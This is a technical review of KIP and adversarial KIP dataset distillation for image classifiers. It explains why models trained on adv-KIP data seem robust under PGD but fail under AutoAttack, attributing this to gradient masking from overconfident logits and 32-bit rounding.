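### Optimising the images

Nguyen, Chen and Lee called their method Kernel Inducing Points, or KIP. It optimises a small "support" set, with images Xₛ and labels yₛ, so that kernel regression on it predicts the labels of a much larger "target" set of ordinary training images, Xₜ and yₜ. The loss is

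$$L(X_s,y_s)=\tfrac12\,\big\|\,y_t-K_{ts}\,(K_{ss}+\lambda I)^{-1}y_s\,\big\|^2$$

K_ts holds the similarities between target and support images, and K_ss those among the support images. The small constant λ keeps the matrix inversion stable. The procedure is short:

1. Start with a few real images from each class as the support set.
2. Draw a batch of target images, typically several thousand.
3. Compute the two similarity matrices and the loss.
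4. Differentiate the loss with respect to the support pixels, and optionally the labels, then update them by gradient descent.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the accuracy stops improving.

Moving a support image affects the loss through its similarity to the target images and through its similarity to the other support images. Write c = (K_ss + λI)⁻¹yₛ for the weights and r = yₜ − K_ts c for the errors on the target set. For a single output, a small change in the support images changes the loss by

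$$dL=-\,r^{\top}\,(dK_{ts})\,c\;+\;r^{\top}K_{ts}\,(K_{ss}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,(dK_{ss})\,c$$

We can check this on the two-point case with λ = 0. Let the target be an input at 0.2 with label 1. The original predictor gives 0.2 there, so the error is 0.8 and the loss is 0.32. Moving the support point at 1 changes its similarity to the target, which contributes −0.08 to the derivative of the loss with respect to the point's position. It also changes the point's similarity to itself and to the other support point, which contributes 0.56. The total is 0.48, so gradient descent moves the point left. One step with a learning rate of 1 takes it to 0.52, almost where we put it by hand, and cuts the loss to about 0.09.

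Optimising the images requires only one more quantity, the derivative of each kernel entry with respect to the pixels. Each entry is an explicit function of two images, so software can compute this derivative automatically, without storing a training run or computing second derivatives of a training loss. If the images stay fixed, the loss is quadratic in the labels, and a formula gives the best labels directly.

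### What KIP achieved

The 2020 paper used mostly very simple kernels. With the kernel of a fully connected network that had one hidden layer, ten optimised CIFAR-10 images (one per class) gave 40.5% test accuracy, compared with 16.4% for ten random photographs. *Dataset Distillation with Infinitely Wide Convolutional Networks* (Nguyen, Novak and colleagues, 2021) used the kernel of a four-layer convolutional network. Ten optimised images gave 64.7%, more than the 58.1% that the same kernel reached with 1,280 random photographs.

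They also trained finite versions of the network, with 1,024 channels per layer, on the optimised images. The results below are for CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. "Learned labels" means that KIP optimised the labels together with the images.

| Images per class | Learned labels: kernel | Learned labels: network | Fixed labels: kernel | Fixed labels: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.7% | 47.9% | 58.5% | 49.9% |
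| 10 | 75.6% | 58.9% | 67.6% | 62.7% |
| 50 | 78.4% | 66.1% | 72.5% | 68.6% |

With the full training set, the kernel reaches 83.2% and the finite network reaches 82.1% or 84.4%, depending on the loss function. The optimised images transfer fairly well, since the network loses only four or five points relative to the kernel with fixed labels and at least ten images per class. On CIFAR-10, the transferred sets also beat the two earlier distillation methods that Nguyen and colleagues used for comparison, both of which optimise the images through real networks. However, the network scores are somewhat favourable to KIP because the researchers tried many training settings and several stages of the optimisation, then selected the best using 5,000 held-out images.

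Learning the labels raises the kernel's accuracy by six to eight points but lowers the network's in every row, so part of what KIP learns is evidently specific to the kernel. The 2021 paper also found that with learned labels, optimising the dataset for longer eventually lowered the network's accuracy. Transfer was much worse on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The network's best scores there were 17 to 18 points below the kernel's.

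Changing the architecture reduced performance further. A dataset optimised for one kernel did significantly worse with another, although choosing a kernel at random for each update reduced the problem. In the 2020 paper, Nguyen and colleagues tested small datasets on LeNet and a Wide ResNet, whose kernels they had not used in the optimisation. The KIP images still beat an equal number of photographs, but less reliably than on networks whose kernels had been used.

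### Compression does not produce robustness

Tsilivis and colleagues tested whether compressing a dataset makes a classifier more robust. It might, because a thousand images standing in for fifty thousand could keep only the most important patterns and lose the faint, non-robust ones. They built KIP datasets with fully connected kernels and attacked the resulting kernel predictors with FGSM, a one-step gradient attack, using perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

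| Dataset | Depth of kernel | KIP images | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 layers | 5,000 | 97.51% | 0.00% |
| MNIST | 7 layers | 30,000 | 98.23% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 layers | 1,000 | 48.45% | 2.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 layers | 5,000 | 52.48% | 0.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 layers | 10,000 | 54.04% | 0.10% |

They also used seven different kernels to test KIP datasets that Nguyen and colleagues had released, with 50 images per class, and FGSM accuracy was 0% every time.

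FGSM is a weak attack, but a stronger one could only lower these scores. A classifier that always predicted "cat" would have 10% robust accuracy, because a tenth of the test images are cats and no perturbation would change its prediction. The 2.50% for the smallest CIFAR-10 set is below that, so it doesn't suggest that heavier compression helps.

The KIP loss helps to explain the failure because it measures accuracy on unperturbed photographs, and so rewards non-robust features just as standard training does. A theorem in the 2020 paper illustrates this for linear kernels, where the predictor is a weighted sum of the pixel values. For nearly all starting points and a small enough λ, KIP converges to a support set that gives a least-squares classifier for the full dataset, provided the support set has at least as many images as there are classes. If that classifier is unique, ten well-chosen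 images can reproduce the classifier learned from all 50,000, along with its adversarial examples.

For more complex kernels, there is only indirect evidence about what KIP keeps. The eigenvectors of a kernel matrix split a predictor into components. In the 2021 paper, the components with the largest eigenvalues accounted for most of the accuracy on natural images, while on KIP images the accuracy was spread more evenly or came mainly from components with small eigenvalues. Tsilivis and Kempe found that robust features tend to correspond to the largest eigenvalues. These findings suggest that KIP may shift the useful information towards less robust features, but the two papers decomposed different kernels on different data, and neither tested this connection.

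The natural fix is to attack the target images before computing the loss, as Tsilivis and colleagues did in their own method, adv-KIP.

### What the kernel leaves out

Computing the kernel for fully connected networks takes little computation, because each entry depends only on a few inner products of the two images. Computing a convolutional kernel requires tracking correlations between individual pixels, and pooling layers, which average neighbouring positions, greatly increase the computation. On one graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, Nguyen and colleagues could compute the fully connected kernel for a block of about 10,000 by 10,000 images at once, but only 18 by 18 for their convolutional network with pooling.

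With 100 support images and 5,000 target images, one update using that convolutional kernel took about 460 seconds of processor time. A thousand updates would take more than five days on a single processor, so they used hundreds in parallel. Processor time also grows roughly with the square of the support set's size once that set is larger than the target batch. At the same speed, one update to a support set of 40,000 images would take about ten days, which is a serious obstacle to making a full-size robust dataset. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore worked with shallow kernels, and their largest datasets used fully connected ones, which are poor image classifiers.

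The other main limitation is that a constant kernel describes a network that never learns new features, and more computing power would not fix this. The network's gradients at initialisation already determine which images count as similar, and training only finds the right weights. Tsilivis and Kempe cite several experiments in which the kernels of networks of ordinary proportions change substantially when trained with large learning rates. KIP calculates how a pixel would affect a network with a fixed kernel, so the effect on a real network may be different.

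Clean accuracy fell by a few points in the transfer experiments, which suggests that it can tolerate this mismatch. The mismatch could matter far more for robustness. Clean accuracy only requires the kernel and the network to agree on most test images, whereas robustness also requires the network to be right at every point within the perturbation budget around those images, including points where the kernel's output does not predict the network's.

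Tsilivis and Kempe showed that adversarial examples computed from the kernel fool the corresponding finite networks, at least for wide two-layer networks trained with small learning rates. This is good evidence that vulnerability transfers from the kernel to the network, for which one shared adversarial example is enough. Robustness would transfer only if the network had no adversarial examples beyond those that fool the kernel.

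## How robust are models trained on adv-KIP data?

Adv-KIP, or adversarial KIP, adds an attack to the KIP loop, so it optimises the training images for accuracy on attacked photographs instead of ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the small convolutional networks that Tsilivis and colleagues trained on the resulting data got almost every image wrong under AutoAttack, although under PGD they kept about twice as much accuracy as adversarially trained networks of the same design.

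### The algorithm

Adv-KIP has the same support set (images X_S, labels Y_S) and target set (X_T, Y_T) as KIP, but it looks for the support set with the lowest loss on the targets after an attack:

$$\min_{X_S,\,Y_S}\; L\big(K_{\tilde T S}\,K_{SS}^{-1}\,Y_S,\;Y_T\big),\qquad \tilde X_T = X_T+\tilde\delta$$

Here δ̃ is the permitted perturbation that most increases the loss of the kernel predictor itself. The procedure runs as follows.

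1. Draw a support set at random from the training data, with its ordinary labels.
2. Draw a fresh target set from the same training data.
3. Attack the targets with PGD, following the gradient of the kernel predictor's cross-entropy loss.
4. Compute the predictor's loss on the attacked targets and move the support pixels down its gradient.
5. Update the support labels in the same way.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when robust accuracy on held-out images no longer improves.

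Step 3 needs the gradient of the loss with respect to a target image x. Let c_ij be the weight that support image i carries for class j, p_j the probability that the predictor gives class j, and y_j the true label (1 for the right class, 0 for the others). Then

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_j (p_j-y_j)\sum_i c_{ij}\,\nabla_x k(x,x_i)$$

The attack therefore makes x more similar to support images that count towards wrong classes and less similar to those that count towards the correct class. The weights c depend only on the support set, so they stay fixed during the attack. The software has to solve the system of equations for them (40,000 by 40,000 in the CIFAR-10 experiments) only once per round.

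As written, step 4 treats the attacked images as fixed, even though changing the support set would change the attack. Adversarial training makes the same simplification, which gives the correct gradient if PGD has found the worst perturbation and there is only one. If PGD hasn't found it, the update improves accuracy against PGD but may not help against the perturbations that PGD missed.

### A case with one support image

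A linear example shows what the attack in the loop changes. Suppose that each input consists of two numbers. The first equals the label, 1 or −1, in 90% of cases and its opposite in the rest. The second is always 0.2 times the label. The attacker may shift each number by up to 0.4. Let the kernel be the inner product of two inputs, and let the support set be a single input s with label 1. The predictor is then

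$$f(x)=\frac{x\cdot s}{s\cdot s}$$

KIP would produce s = (0, 0.2). This makes f five times the input's second number, which equals the label on every clean input, so the loss is zero. But the attacker can change 0.2 to −0.2 and flip every prediction.

Adv-KIP computes the loss after that shift. Any weight on the second number now increases the loss, and with a squared loss the best support input is s = (1.3, 0). Clean accuracy falls from 100% to 90%, while accuracy under attack rises from 0% to 90%. A linear model trained on this one input by gradient descent from zero weights learns the same f, so it is equally robust. Whether the robustness also transfers to deep networks has to be tested experimentally.

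### The choices Tsilivis and colleagues made

The adv-KIP experiments used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Optimising the data involved ten PGD steps per attack for MNIST and six for CIFAR-10. Other runs used a single step, which amounts to FGSM. FGSM was always the weaker attack, and models trained on data optimised against more steps also resisted it.

In steps 4 and 5, cross-entropy loss worked marginally better than squared error on MNIST. Adv-KIP also learns the labels, though this made little difference compared with keeping them fixed. In KIP, by contrast, learned labels clearly raised the kernel's accuracy.

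In all the experiments, a larger support set gave better results, while the size of the target set had much less effect. With fully connected kernels, the researchers used 30,000 support images for MNIST and 40,000 for CIFAR-10, and 10,000 targets. So adv-KIP hardly compresses the data, and on CIFAR-10 it adjusts about 123 million pixel values. The convolutional kernel was so computationally demanding that they had to stop at 5,000 support images and 1,000 targets, and they tried it only on MNIST.

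### Results on the kernels

At the start of the optimisation, the kernel predictors had essentially no robustness. It then rose steadily over a thousand or more rounds, with almost no loss of clean accuracy on MNIST. The workshop version of the paper gives these final test scores, with as many PGD steps in the test as in the optimisation:

| Dataset | Kernel | Support images | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD |
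|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional, 3 layers | 5,000 | 96.31% | 94.82% | 76.62% |
| MNIST | Fully connected, 7 layers | 30,000 | 97.21% | 67.04% | 50.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected, 2 layers | 40,000 | 59.65% | 20.49% | 20.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected, 3 layers | 40,000 | 59.95% | 21.67% | 21.56% |

A revision from January 2023 reports a better result for the last of these, 60.14% clean and 36.30% under PGD.

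Ordinary KIP datasets scored close to zero under FGSM, so including the attack in the loop clearly has an effect. The convolutional kernel also did much better than the fully connected one, with a sixth as many images. Tsilivis and colleagues took this as a sign that convolutional kernels may be easier to optimise, but unfortunately nobody had the resources to run one at full size. The tests were lenient, since they used ten steps of the same attack that shaped the data, which is about the easiest multi-step test possible.

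### Transfer to wide networks

Next they trained fully connected networks with 1,024 units per layer, the finite counterparts of the kernels. They attacked these networks with 40 PGD steps on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Depth of kernel and network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 layers | 80.08% | 77.67% | 53.85% |
| MNIST | 5 layers | 97.75% | 64.83% | 35.14% |
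| MNIST | 7 layers | 97.45% | 70.58% | 40.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 layers | 46.29% | 20.98% | 16.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 layers | 46.33% | 40.07% | 39.15% |

They concluded that robustness transfers well from a kernel to its network over quite a wide range of learning rates. The result for the seven-layer MNIST network supports this reasonably well, since the network lost about ten points relative to the kernel even though it faced four times as many attack steps.

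The three-layer CIFAR-10 network's results are stranger. Its clean accuracy was about 14 points below the kernel's, yet its PGD accuracy was higher than either figure for the kernel. The workshop paper presents this as a bonus, but there is no obvious reason why the less accurate network should be more robust, because the optimisation measured only the kernel's robustness.

### Transfer to convolutional networks

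To be useful in practice, adv-KIP must work on networks that people might actually use. Tsilivis and colleagues trained AlexNet, VGG11 and a simple network with three convolutional layers on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images optimised for the three-layer fully connected kernel. Training ran for up to 2,000 epochs without data augmentation. For comparison, they adversarially trained the same architectures on the original images for 200 epochs, also without augmentation. Both attacks below use the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

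| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | Standard, adv-KIP data | 72.10% | 67.03% | 0.00% |
| Simple CNN | Adversarial | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |
| AlexNet | Standard, adv-KIP data | 68.87% | 49.06% | 0.89% |
| AlexNet | Adversarial | 44.35% | 24.41% | 18.95% |
| VGG11 | Standard, adv-KIP data | 74.88% | 53.18% | 0.27% |
| VGG11 | Adversarial | 69.65% | 24.68% | 23.85% |

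Models trained on adv-KIP data have higher robust accuracy under PGD than adversarially trained models in every comparison, and they also have higher clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained models are more robust in every comparison. Their robust accuracy is one to six points lower than under PGD, while the adv-KIP models lose nearly all of theirs.

Results on MNIST were similar. The simple CNN trained on adv-KIP images had about 98% clean accuracy and 97% accuracy under 40-step PGD, regardless of which of three kernels was used to produce the images. The adversarially trained network reached 95.82% under the same attack. Under AutoAttack, however, accuracy fell to 0.00% for all three adv-KIP networks, compared with 88.77% for the adversarially trained one.

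The apparent robustness extended to a threat model that adv-KIP had not used. Under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, the simple CNN trained on the CIFAR-10 images had an accuracy of 70.79%, compared with 43.89% for its adversarially trained counterpart. AutoAttack with the same ℓ2 budget reduced the first CNN's accuracy to 0.14%.

The PGD scores should look suspicious even without AutoAttack results. The simple CNN kept 93% of its clean accuracy under PGD. The three-layer kernel for which the images were made kept about 60%, according to the revised figures, and the best adversarially trained network on the RobustBench leaderboard keeps 79% under AutoAttack. It is hard to believe that a tiny, ordinarily trained network with 64 channels per layer would lose proportionally less than either.

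The PGD scores may also be inflated because Tsilivis and colleagues used PGD accuracy to choose the learning rates, as they did with the robust-features dataset, and to decide when to stop training. The results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about ten points for VGG11 under PGD.

During training, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose quickly, and PGD accuracy started to climb only once clean accuracy had nearly levelled off. Tsilivis and colleagues suggested that this might be because adv-KIP uses the formula for the kernel predictor at the end of training. That explanation fits the curve, but so does gradient masking that sets in gradually once the network already classifies the images correctly.

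As for the comparison itself, the adversarial baselines are weak by the standards of the field, and better ones would only widen the gap.

### ResNet20

The January 2023 revision added a fourth architecture, ResNet20, which has shortcut connections that let information skip layers. Trained on the adv-KIP images, it had the best clean accuracy of the four at 81.53%, but only 0.20% accuracy under PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack. Adversarial training, by contrast, worked better on ResNet20 than on the other three, with about 35% accuracy under AutoAttack.

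Ordinary PGD already found adversarial examples for practically every image on this network, so there was no apparent robustness for AutoAttack to disprove. If adv-KIP had been tested only with PGD on the original three networks, its robustness would have seemed to transfer across architectures. Testing one more architecture with PGD was enough to show that the dataset does not make every network robust.

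### Smaller budgets

A method that fails at the usual budget can still help against weaker attackers. The revision therefore includes AutoAttack tests at half the usual budgets, on networks trained on either adv-KIP data or the ℓ∞ version of the robust-features dataset.

| Network | adv-KIP, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Robust features, ℓ∞ 4/255 | adv-KIP, ℓ2 64/255 | Robust features, ℓ2 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
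| Simple CNN | 0.02% | 0.02% | 7.48% | 4.91% |
| AlexNet | 4.98% | 0.98% | 19.27% | 5.98% |
| VGG11 | 6.20% | 3.92% | 31.41% | 19.85% |
| ResNet20 | 0.00% | 0.02% | 0.69% | 4.12% |

Halving the ℓ∞ budget hardly helps. Every score in those columns is below the 10% that a classifier would get by always predicting the same class. Accuracy is higher under the smaller ℓ2 budget, where VGG11 classifies nearly a third of the images correctly.

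VGG11's 31.41% is the best evidence that adv-KIP data makes a network more robust, but, as with the robust-features dataset, there is no VGG11 trained on the original photographs to compare it with. Even if the data accounts for all of that robustness, VGG11 still falls to 8.56% at the usual ℓ2 budget.

AlexNet was more robust when trained on the adv-KIP data than on the robust-features data, and so was VGG11 at the smaller perturbation budgets. ResNet20 did better with the robust-features data, both under AutoAttack at 64/255 and under ordinary PGD, where it scored 7.35% against 0.20% with adv-KIP. These results only partly support Tsilivis and colleagues' description of the adv-KIP data as consistently more robust across several models.

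### What changed between the versions of the paper

The paper first appeared in July 2022, and the authors presented it that summer at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference. That version already included AutoAttack. Its abstract says that the datasets give very high robustness against PGD, but that this robustness is "somewhat fallacious" because other attacks fool the models. "Somewhat" understates a fall from 67% to zero, but the abstract discloses the problem clearly.

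The workshop paper tested three convolutional networks, using FGSM, PGD in both norms, and AutoAttack at the usual ℓ∞ budget. Its body describes "astonishing defense properties" against PGD and calls the approach a very promising direction. The adv-KIP networks' robustness collapsed under AutoAttack. Those scores are in an appendix, and the discussion covers the collapse briefly.

The January 2023 revision tested the method much more thoroughly, and nearly all of the results were evidence against the robustness being real. Besides testing ResNet20 and the smaller budgets, it ran the four components of AutoAttack separately and compared the networks' confidence with their accuracy. It also examined a robust-features dataset made with an ℓ∞-trained filter, whereas the workshop paper had used only the public ℓ2 one.

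Yet the revised abstract is less critical of adv-KIP than the first. It no longer uses the word "fallacious", and it says that the experiments demonstrate the method's effectiveness while pointing out its "current shortcomings". Its doubts are now about the general aim, and it calls becoming robust through standard training on a suitable dataset "more challenging than previously thought". That is a fair conclusion from the experiments, but someone who read only the abstract might think that adv-KIP partly meets the challenge, which it does not do at the usual ℓ∞ budget.

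### Attempts to repair the method

The workshop paper proposed three repairs: penalising small gradients during the optimisation, using different attacks in the inner loop, and mixing clean and robust losses in the outer loop. An appendix to the revision reports one experiment on each of the last two.

For the inner loop, Tsilivis and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the "difference of logits ratio", or DLR, a loss that Croce and Hein had introduced with AutoAttack. Let t be the score of the true class, w the highest score among the wrong classes, and h₁ and h₃ the highest and third-highest scores overall. Then

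$$\text{DLR}=\frac{w-t}{h_1-h_3}$$

If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves it at −0.5, whereas cross-entropy would shrink from 0.14 to almost zero. An attack on DLR therefore still has a usable gradient when a model is extremely confident, while attacks on cross-entropy can fail.

For the outer loop, they used TRADES, a loss from adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stability. If f is the kernel predictor built from the support set, adv-KIP now minimises

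$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{x'}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)$$

where x′ ranges over all permitted perturbations of x. The left-hand term rewards correct answers on unperturbed images. The other penalises any change in the output under attack, whether or not the original answer was right, and a larger λ gives it more influence.

Both variants used 40,000 support images and the three-layer fully connected kernel. The scores below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

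| Network | PGD: original | PGD: DLR | PGD: TRADES | AutoAttack: original | AutoAttack: DLR | AutoAttack: TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 67.03% | 64.88% | 58.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AlexNet | 49.06% | 47.08% | 47.08% | 0.89% | 0.11% | 0.29% |
| VGG11 | 53.18% | 62.76% | 60.61% | 0.27% | 2.11% | 3.58% |

Tsilivis and colleagues saw no notable change from the original results, which seems right. VGG11's accuracy under AutoAttack rose slightly to 3.58%, but that is still well below what always guessing the same class would give, and TRADES lowered its clean accuracy from 74.88% to 68.31%. The other two networks did not improve.

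The DLR variant's failure is more informative because that variant directly targeted the weakness AutoAttack had exposed. Either the stronger inner attack still did not make the kernel predictor truly robust, or it did and the networks did not become robust by training on the data. Both variants change only the kernel's optimisation objective, and the networks still train on the ordinary loss. Running AutoAttack on the kernel predictors would help to separate the two explanations. FGSM and PGD, the attacks used for the kernel scores above, cannot do this because they follow the same kind of gradient that adv-KIP used to make the data.

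## Why do gradient attacks fail on these models when other attacks succeed?

PGD misses most of the adversarial examples that AutoAttack finds on these networks, because the gradients it follows do not lead to them. This is called gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients, and it depends on which gradient the attacker follows. For the simple CNN trained on adv-KIP data, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is nearly useless, but an attacker who follows the gradients of the logits fools the network on every image. Since some gradient attacks succeed, the loss is the most likely reason that others fail.

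### How overconfidence weakens the gradient

A classifier turns its logits z into probabilities p by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If y is the true class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \text{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Each logit's gradient is therefore weighted by the predicted probability minus the label, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With two classes, if the true logit exceeds the wrong one by g, the weights are −1/(1 + eᵍ) and 1/(1 + eᵍ). Their size is 0.12 when g is 2 and 0.000045 when g is 10.

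A classifier can have a large gap between its logits without being robust. Multiplying every logit by ten turns a gap of 2 into a gap of 20 but doesn't change which logit is highest for any image. The classifier therefore makes the same predictions and has the same adversarial examples as before, but its cross-entropy gradients are far smaller on the images it classifies correctly.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so small gradients alone don't stop it. An entry of 10⁻⁹ moves a pixel as far as an entry of 1,000. PGD fails if the computer rounds the gradient to zero, or if the signs no longer point towards an adversarial example.

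### What 32-bit arithmetic does

Neural networks usually run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. In the two-class case, the software computes the true class's probability as 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). The denominator rounds to 1 once e⁻ᵍ falls below 2⁻²⁴, which happens when the gap g reaches about 17. The computed probability is then exactly 1, and the true class's weight is exactly 0.

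The wrong class's weight stays nonzero at much larger gaps because the software doesn't have to add it to anything large. The weight is roughly e⁻ᵍ, where g is the gap, and 32-bit numbers keep full precision down to 2⁻¹²⁶, which corresponds to a gap of about 87. Some processors replace anything smaller with zero, while others continue with fewer digits down to 2⁻¹⁴⁹, or a gap of about 103.

| Logit gap | Exact size of both weights | Computed true-class weight | Computed wrong-class weight |
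|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | −4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 50 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 |

At a logit gap of 110, the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't change the image. At gaps of 20 or 50, PGD still changes the image, but possibly in the wrong direction. Suppose brightening a pixel by one unit raises the true class's logit by 3 and the wrong class's by 1. The attacker should darken the pixel, which narrows the gap by 2 per unit. But the true-class term has been rounded to zero, so the computed gradient contains only the wrong class's +1, and PGD brightens the pixel, which widens the gap.

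These thresholds are approximate. With nine equally likely wrong classes, the first rises to about 19. The gradient also passes back through the network's layers, where further multiplications can push it below the smallest representable number sooner.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The DLR loss, which Tsilivis and colleagues tried inside adv-KIP, avoids this problem. It divides one difference between logits by another, so scaling all the logits by a constant doesn't change the loss or its gradient. DLR also involves no exponentials. If the true class has a logit of 100 and the next two have 0 and −50, the cross-entropy weights are about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, but the DLR weights on the three logits are about −0.002, 0.007 and −0.004, which are easy to represent in 32 bits.

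APGD-T, AutoAttack's targeted gradient attack, uses a variant. If t is the true class's logit, s is the logit of the wrong class it is aiming for, and h₁, h₃ and h₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits, it maximises

$$\frac{s-t}{h_1-(h_3+h_4)/2}$$

The denominator has to change because the target might be the third-highest class. With the original denominator, h₁ − h₃, the loss would then be exactly −1 as long as the ranking held, so its gradient would be zero.

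### Which attacks succeed

Tsilivis and colleagues ran the four components of AutoAttack separately, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. For comparison, the last row below gives Croce and Hein's results for an adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues.

| Training | Network | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adv-KIP data | Simple CNN | 66.33% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
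| adv-KIP data | AlexNet | 44.55% | 1.44% | 7.42% | 5.41% |
| adv-KIP data | VGG11 | 48.81% | 0.63% | 6.33% | 9.06% |
| adv-KIP data | ResNet20 | 0.36% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Public robust-features data | Simple CNN | 60.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.07% |
| Public robust-features data | AlexNet | 21.42% | 0.15% | 0.18% | 0.93% |
| Public robust-features data | VGG11 | 38.46% | 0.95% | 4.42% | 6.31% |
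| Public robust-features data | ResNet20 | 0.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.21% |
| Adversarial | WideResNet | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% |

APGD-CE leaves the simple CNN with almost the same accuracy as ordinary PGD, so adjusting the step size automatically doesn't help. APGD-T runs the same search with a different loss and fools the network on every image. FAB-T, which uses the gradients of the logits, also fools it on every image. Square, which uses no gradients, independently confirms the result.

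Square is normally the weakest of the four attacks on CIFAR-10, as it is against the adversarially trained network. It uses only the model's output scores, so it should not beat an attack with access to every weight. Here it does so by 66 points, so the normally stronger attack must be failing for some reason other than a lack of adversarial examples.

The ℓ∞ version of the robust-features dataset gave a similar pattern. The simple CNN scored 52.18% under APGD-CE and at most 0.03% under each of the other attacks. VGG11 scored 29.72% under APGD-CE and less than 5% under each of the others. ResNet20 again differed, scoring only 9.37% under APGD-CE, so the amount of masking depends heavily on the architecture as well as the data.

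APGD-T differs from APGD-CE both in its loss and in trying nine target classes in turn. Croce and Hein's tests on other networks suggest that the loss matters much more. One defended network scored 79.67% under APGD-CE, 44.50% under an untargeted attack using the DLR loss, and 41.16% under the targeted version. Another scored 89.48%, 0.49% and 0.00% under the same three attacks.

### What happens during training

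Tsilivis and colleagues also tracked the simple CNN during training. On the adv-KIP images, the late rise in PGD accuracy began after about 250 epochs, once the training loss had reached zero.

In exact arithmetic, cross-entropy never reaches zero. For a correctly classified training image it is about e⁻ᵍ, where g is the gap between the correct class's logit and the next largest, so training can always lower the loss by widening that gap. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up all its logits lowers the loss on all of them. Tsilivis and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which adjusts its steps for the size of recent gradients, so even tiny gradients can keep the weights moving. It is therefore plausible that the predictions settle first, the logits keep growing, and PGD then starts to fail.

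The paper's own explanation for the delay relies on the kernel formula, but the kernel can't be the whole explanation, because the accuracy curves looked very similar on the robust-features dataset, which was built without a kernel.

They then divided the test images into those the network classified correctly and those it got wrong. The loss and the size of its gradient with respect to the image gradually vanished on the correctly classified images but kept growing on the others. The same happened with the robust-features dataset.

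Growing logits would produce both trends. If the network prefers a wrong class by a large gap g, the loss is about g and the weights on the two logits are close to −1 and 1. At a gap of 10, doubling every logit cuts the loss on a correctly classified image from 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁹. On a misclassified image, it raises the loss from 10 to 20 and doubles the gradient. Tsilivis and colleagues interpret the curves as a trade-off in which the model performs worse on misclassified images to fit the rest in a "pseudo robust way". That may be true, but rescaling the logits would produce the same pattern without changing any predictions.

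The network's confidence (the probability it assigns to its chosen class) ended up close to 1 on nearly all test images, which must include many that it misclassified, since its clean accuracy is only 72%. In contrast, the adversarially trained network's loss fell on all the data together, and its confidence was lower than its accuracy.

### What the measurements leave open

The attack results show that nearly every image has adversarial examples and that attacks on cross-entropy miss most of them. The training curves show that these failures occur alongside extreme confidence and vanishing average gradients. Rounding probably causes the failures, but this is an inference from the evidence.

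High confidence alone is weak evidence of gradient masking. *SOAR* (2020), which proposes a different defence, reports an average confidence of 70.33% for an adversarially trained network and 99.99% for one version of its own model, where the high confidence pointed to masking. But an ordinary network had 98.11%, and PGD breaks ordinary networks easily. Confidence is weak evidence partly because probabilities hide the size of the gap between logits. In the two-class case, a confidence of 99.99% corresponds to a gap of only about 9, which 32-bit arithmetic handles well, but on a histogram of confidence it looks the same as a gap of 100.

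Average gradient size has a similar weakness, since PGD works even with tiny gradients if their signs are right. Tsilivis and colleagues do not report the logit gaps or the share of gradient entries that were exactly zero, and either would be more informative.

The gradients of the kernel predictor also shrank while adv-KIP was optimising the data. This is consistent with gradient masking, but also with real robustness, since a predictor whose output barely changes within the perturbation budget must have small gradients over most of that region.

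The role of the data is also uncertain. Tsilivis and colleagues write that masking can be "a property of the data alone", but they don't report PGD scores for the same networks trained for up to 2,000 epochs on the original photographs. Long training without data augmentation might cause some of the overconfidence regardless of the images.

### Testing the explanation directly

The most direct test is to divide the logits by a constant and run the same attack again. This doesn't change the model's predictions, so if the attack now succeeds, it failed before because of the scale of the logits.

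Croce and Hein tested the effect of rescaling logits on a CIFAR-10 network that scored 79.67% under APGD-CE, taken from an earlier defence. At the original scale, nearly every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. They divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, and found that rescaling alone made the measurement of robustness much more accurate.

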